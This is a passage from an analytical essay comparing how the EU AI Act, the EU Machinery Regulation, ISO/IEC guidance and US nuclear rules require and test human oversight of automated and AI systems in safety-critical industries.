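| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to AI in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, and new AI requirements for machinery must apply |
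| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had not set up enforcement authorities.

Older systems get a further exemption. Suppose a supplier sells the first unit of a grid tool in November 2027 and a private company buys another unit of the same model in 2031. Neither the supplier nor the company has to meet Article 14, provided that the design has not changed significantly. Operators could therefore oversee new installations under the old rules for years. A buyer who wants Article 14's protections sooner can write them into the contract.

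### Machines that move and machines that learn

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is more specific about what a supervisor can do. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. For example, the supervisor of a driverless truck carrying drums of solvent around a chemical site must receive a full and accurate view of what the truck is doing, and an alert when a present or approaching danger requires action.

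The supervisory function allows the supervisor only to start the truck, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor can do so only if they can see the area, directly or by camera, and the truck's protective devices are working. If the function is inactive, the truck must not run. This default is much safer than any a conflict-resolution tool can have, because a truck can stop and wait, unlike an aircraft in flight.

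The regulation does not cap the number of trucks per supervisor, so a supervisor could fall behind even if every truck complied. If one person watched 20 trucks and each sent two alerts an hour at random times, 40 alerts would arrive every hour. If each alert took a minute to handle, there would be a 49 percent chance of another arriving before the supervisor had finished.

For machines whose behaviour changes as they learn ("self-evolving behaviour"), the regulation limits the machine itself instead of relying on someone to notice a bad change. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if the change could create a hazard. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must also allow data on its safety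 decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year.

Where relevant, the regulation also requires a machine to communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. A truck might display its next route and mark the blocked aisle that made it turn. This is more useful than a statement that the route is optimal, because an operator can check the aisle.

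Until July 2026, high-risk AI in machinery was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The European Union then moved machinery to the list of sectors, such as aviation, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP describes the change as a move towards a sector-specific approach. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

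For about 18 months from January 2027, new machines will have to meet the regulation's own rules but not Article 14. The gap matters little for the truck, which is already subject to detailed rules on supervision, but more for a fixed machine that recommends actions to an operator, because the supervisory function applies only to mobile machines.

### AI inside a safety function

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed, such as the shutdown system that closes a column's feed valve at 90 percent. Established standards, including IEC 61511 for process plants, assume that engineers can specify what the equipment should do and show that it does so. A neural network fits this assumption poorly because it learns its behaviour from examples.

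ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, helps engineers decide how much this matters by classifying uses of AI according to their connection to a safety function. On the distillation column, a neural network that decides when to close the feed valve would be part of the safety function. An algorithm that optimises steam use would be outside it but could affect how often the shutdown system acts. An algorithm that only drafts production reports, on a separate network, would have no effect on safety.

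The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and engineers can identify them. No known set of methods would give enough assurance for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be Class I, but a large neural network that processes camera images would be much harder to place there.

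One option in the report is to have a conventional program limit what the AI can do. The program could, for example, stop an algorithm from opening the column's feed valve beyond 60 percent. It works at machine speed and avoids the lapses that boredom causes in human supervisors, but it catches only errors that engineers have anticipated well enough to set a limit.

A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide requirements, guidance and examples. These documents mainly concern evidence about the technology. Relying on an operator to catch its mistakes still requires separate evidence, such as evidence that the time and alarm conditions plants apply before counting an operator's response as a safeguard have been met.

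### How the US nuclear regulator reviews the human role

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines operators' tasks much more closely than the EU's general AI law requires. NRC staff use the guide NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review 12 elements of an applicant's human factors work, from lessons learned at older plants to monitoring crews once the new plant is running.

If a reactor loses its normal cooling water, a backup pump must start within seconds. The crew then has 40 minutes to switch to another source before the pump's tank is empty.

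- In function allocation, the designers list what has to happen to keep the reactor safe and give each job to people, automation or both, with reasons. The pump start goes to automation because no crew could do it reliably in seconds. Switching the water source might go to the crew, who can judge which source is usable.
- In task analysis, they work out what the crew needs for that job, including an alarm, a reading of the tank's level, valve controls and enough time. If the job takes 25 minutes and a valve that sticks would add 20, the designers have found a problem before building anything.
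- In validation, trained crews work through realistic scenarios, including equipment failures, in a simulator that reproduces the finished control room. The applicant sets the pass criteria beforehand and has to resolve the important problems that the tests reveal.

The simulator can expose faults that a review of drawings would miss, such as an alarm that sounds while the crew is busy with a more urgent one. It cannot prove that crews are highly reliable. If eight crews all switched the water source in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Process plants commonly assume a failure rate of one in ten for an operator's response to an alarm. To show a rate below that at the same confidence, 29 crews would all have to succeed.

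NRC regulations also bar anyone at an operating reactor from using equipment that could affect its power, other than the controls themselves, without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The rule sets no test for each consent, but the NRC licenses each operator after written and practical examinations, and operators take a practical test every year. The licence is evidence of general competence, but it does not show how often an operator would refuse a plausible but wrong request.

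### Reactors that depend less on their operators

Many advanced reactor designs rely on physical effects, such as natural circulation of the coolant, that work without human action. In October 2024 the NRC proposed licensing rules for these designs, called Part 53, that would match the human role to the design. Applicants would still have to explain how people, automation and passive features together perform each safety function.

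If a plant could keep the consequences of accidents within limits without human action, it could use "generally licensed" operators. The plant's owner would train and test them under an NRC-approved programme, and the NRC would not examine each one. The operators would still monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down.

The proposal would also let automation raise and lower a reactor's output to follow demand on the grid. A safeguard would have to be able to refuse any demand that threatened safe operation, but it could be an automatic protection system, an automated controller or a licensed operator, so a person's consent would not always be required. As with a chemical plant that has an independent shutdown system, the case for a smaller human role is only as strong as the evidence that the reactor can stay safe without human intervention.

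### Green's objection and the reply

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argued that people cannot do what most of these policies require, and that requiring oversight anyway gives false reassurance that faulty algorithms are acceptable. The overseer may also be blamed for errors that designers or managers caused.

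Much of this applies to Article 14, which relies on people to notice anomalies in software that is nearly always right, the situation in which experiments find them least reliable. But Green was writing about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where an official's judgement may be the main protection against a wrong prediction. A plant can also have a relief valve and an automatic shutdown, so poor oversight does less damage there, provided that nobody has used human oversight as a reason to leave out the other safeguards.

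Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence. In the power company's case, the managers would have to show that operators catch bad disconnections before citing those operators as a safeguard.

The usual reply is that oversight can be specified and tested, which accepts much of Green's argument. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For the power company, a checklist would record whether the operator has a stop button. An experiment would give operators a mix of sound and dangerous disconnection plans in a simulator and measure how many of the dangerous ones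 they stopped in time. The checklist is much cheaper, but a system could pass it even if its operators never pressed the button.

A European standard now in draft could push companies towards experiments. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has clauses on the time available to react, on overload, and on what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also has clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Comments on the draft closed on 7 October, according to DIN. If the EU adopts the standard under the AI Act, a supplier that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of Article 14. The rigour of the test for automation bias could therefore matter more than the wording of the law.

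### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, describes a way to specify oversight before testing it. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divides the work into three layers. People in the real-time layer handle individual outputs. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns and change the software, the training or the organisation. Compliance staff check that everyone follows the rules and can demand corrections.

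Air traffic control is one of the framework's four worked examples. If aircraft B broadcast a position that was 7.5 miles wrong, the layers would work as follows. The controller notices that B's conflict zone does not match the radar and rejects the proposed turn. Engineers replay the logged data, trace the error to a delayed message, and make the software compare the two positions. Compliance staff confirm that the fix works and can suspend the system if it does not.

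The framework also divides the controller's part into conditions that can fail separately. The mismatch must be on the screen, and the controller must notice it and interpret it correctly. The controller must also have the authority and skill to act, and an action must still be feasible. The participants in Borst's experiment who misdiagnosed the position error failed at interpretation, so better alerts would not have helped them much, but training or a clearer display might have.

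For the real-time layer, the example lists six responses to a recommendation: accept it, override it, modify it, ask someone else to verify it, disable the function, or escalate the problem. A controller with a minute to judge a turn could realistically manage the first three. The example also lists workload and unclear responsibility between controllers and their shift managers as risks. A control centre can define responsibilities in writing, but controlling workload requires limits on traffic or recommendations.

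The worked example is too optimistic in describing infeasible oversight as "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. That may be true while controllers choose the clearances themselves, but it would not be true for a remote controller whom software alerts with seven seconds left to decide. The example also measures success mainly by the number and severity of safety incidents. Incidents are so rare that a centre could go years without one while its controllers approved most of the wrong proposals they saw. Recording errors that cause no incident, which the example also suggests, is more informative.

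### Which rules require evidence of performance

| Rule or guidance | What the person must be able to do | Evidence about the person's performance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Oversight must be effective, with no set measure or pass mark |
| Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | See the machine, and start, stop or move it to safety | None on how well the supervisor notices danger |
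| NRC consent rule | Know of and agree to the work | None for each consent, but the operator has passed examinations |
| NUREG-0711 | Perform the tasks that the design assigns to people | Crews meet preset criteria in a simulator |
| IEC 61511 and alarm practice | Respond to a specific alarm in time | Needed if the plant counts the response as a safeguard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Depends on the design | None required, since it is guidance on the technology |

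The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring only that a supervisor be present and properly equipped. That requirement is defensible for a truck that stops when supervision fails, because its safety depends less on the supervisor's vigilance. It would be inadequate for a grid tool whose errors only an attentive operator could catch.

NUREG-0711 calls for the most direct evidence, because crews must perform the job in a test they can fail. But its scenarios mostly test whether crews can control the plant, and an applicant could meet the criteria without measuring how often crews approve bad advice. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum share of wrong proposals that a supervisor must catch. Article 14 could still come to require measuring that share, without any change to its text, if standards bodies and courts decide that oversight must be tested before a supplier can call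 it effective.
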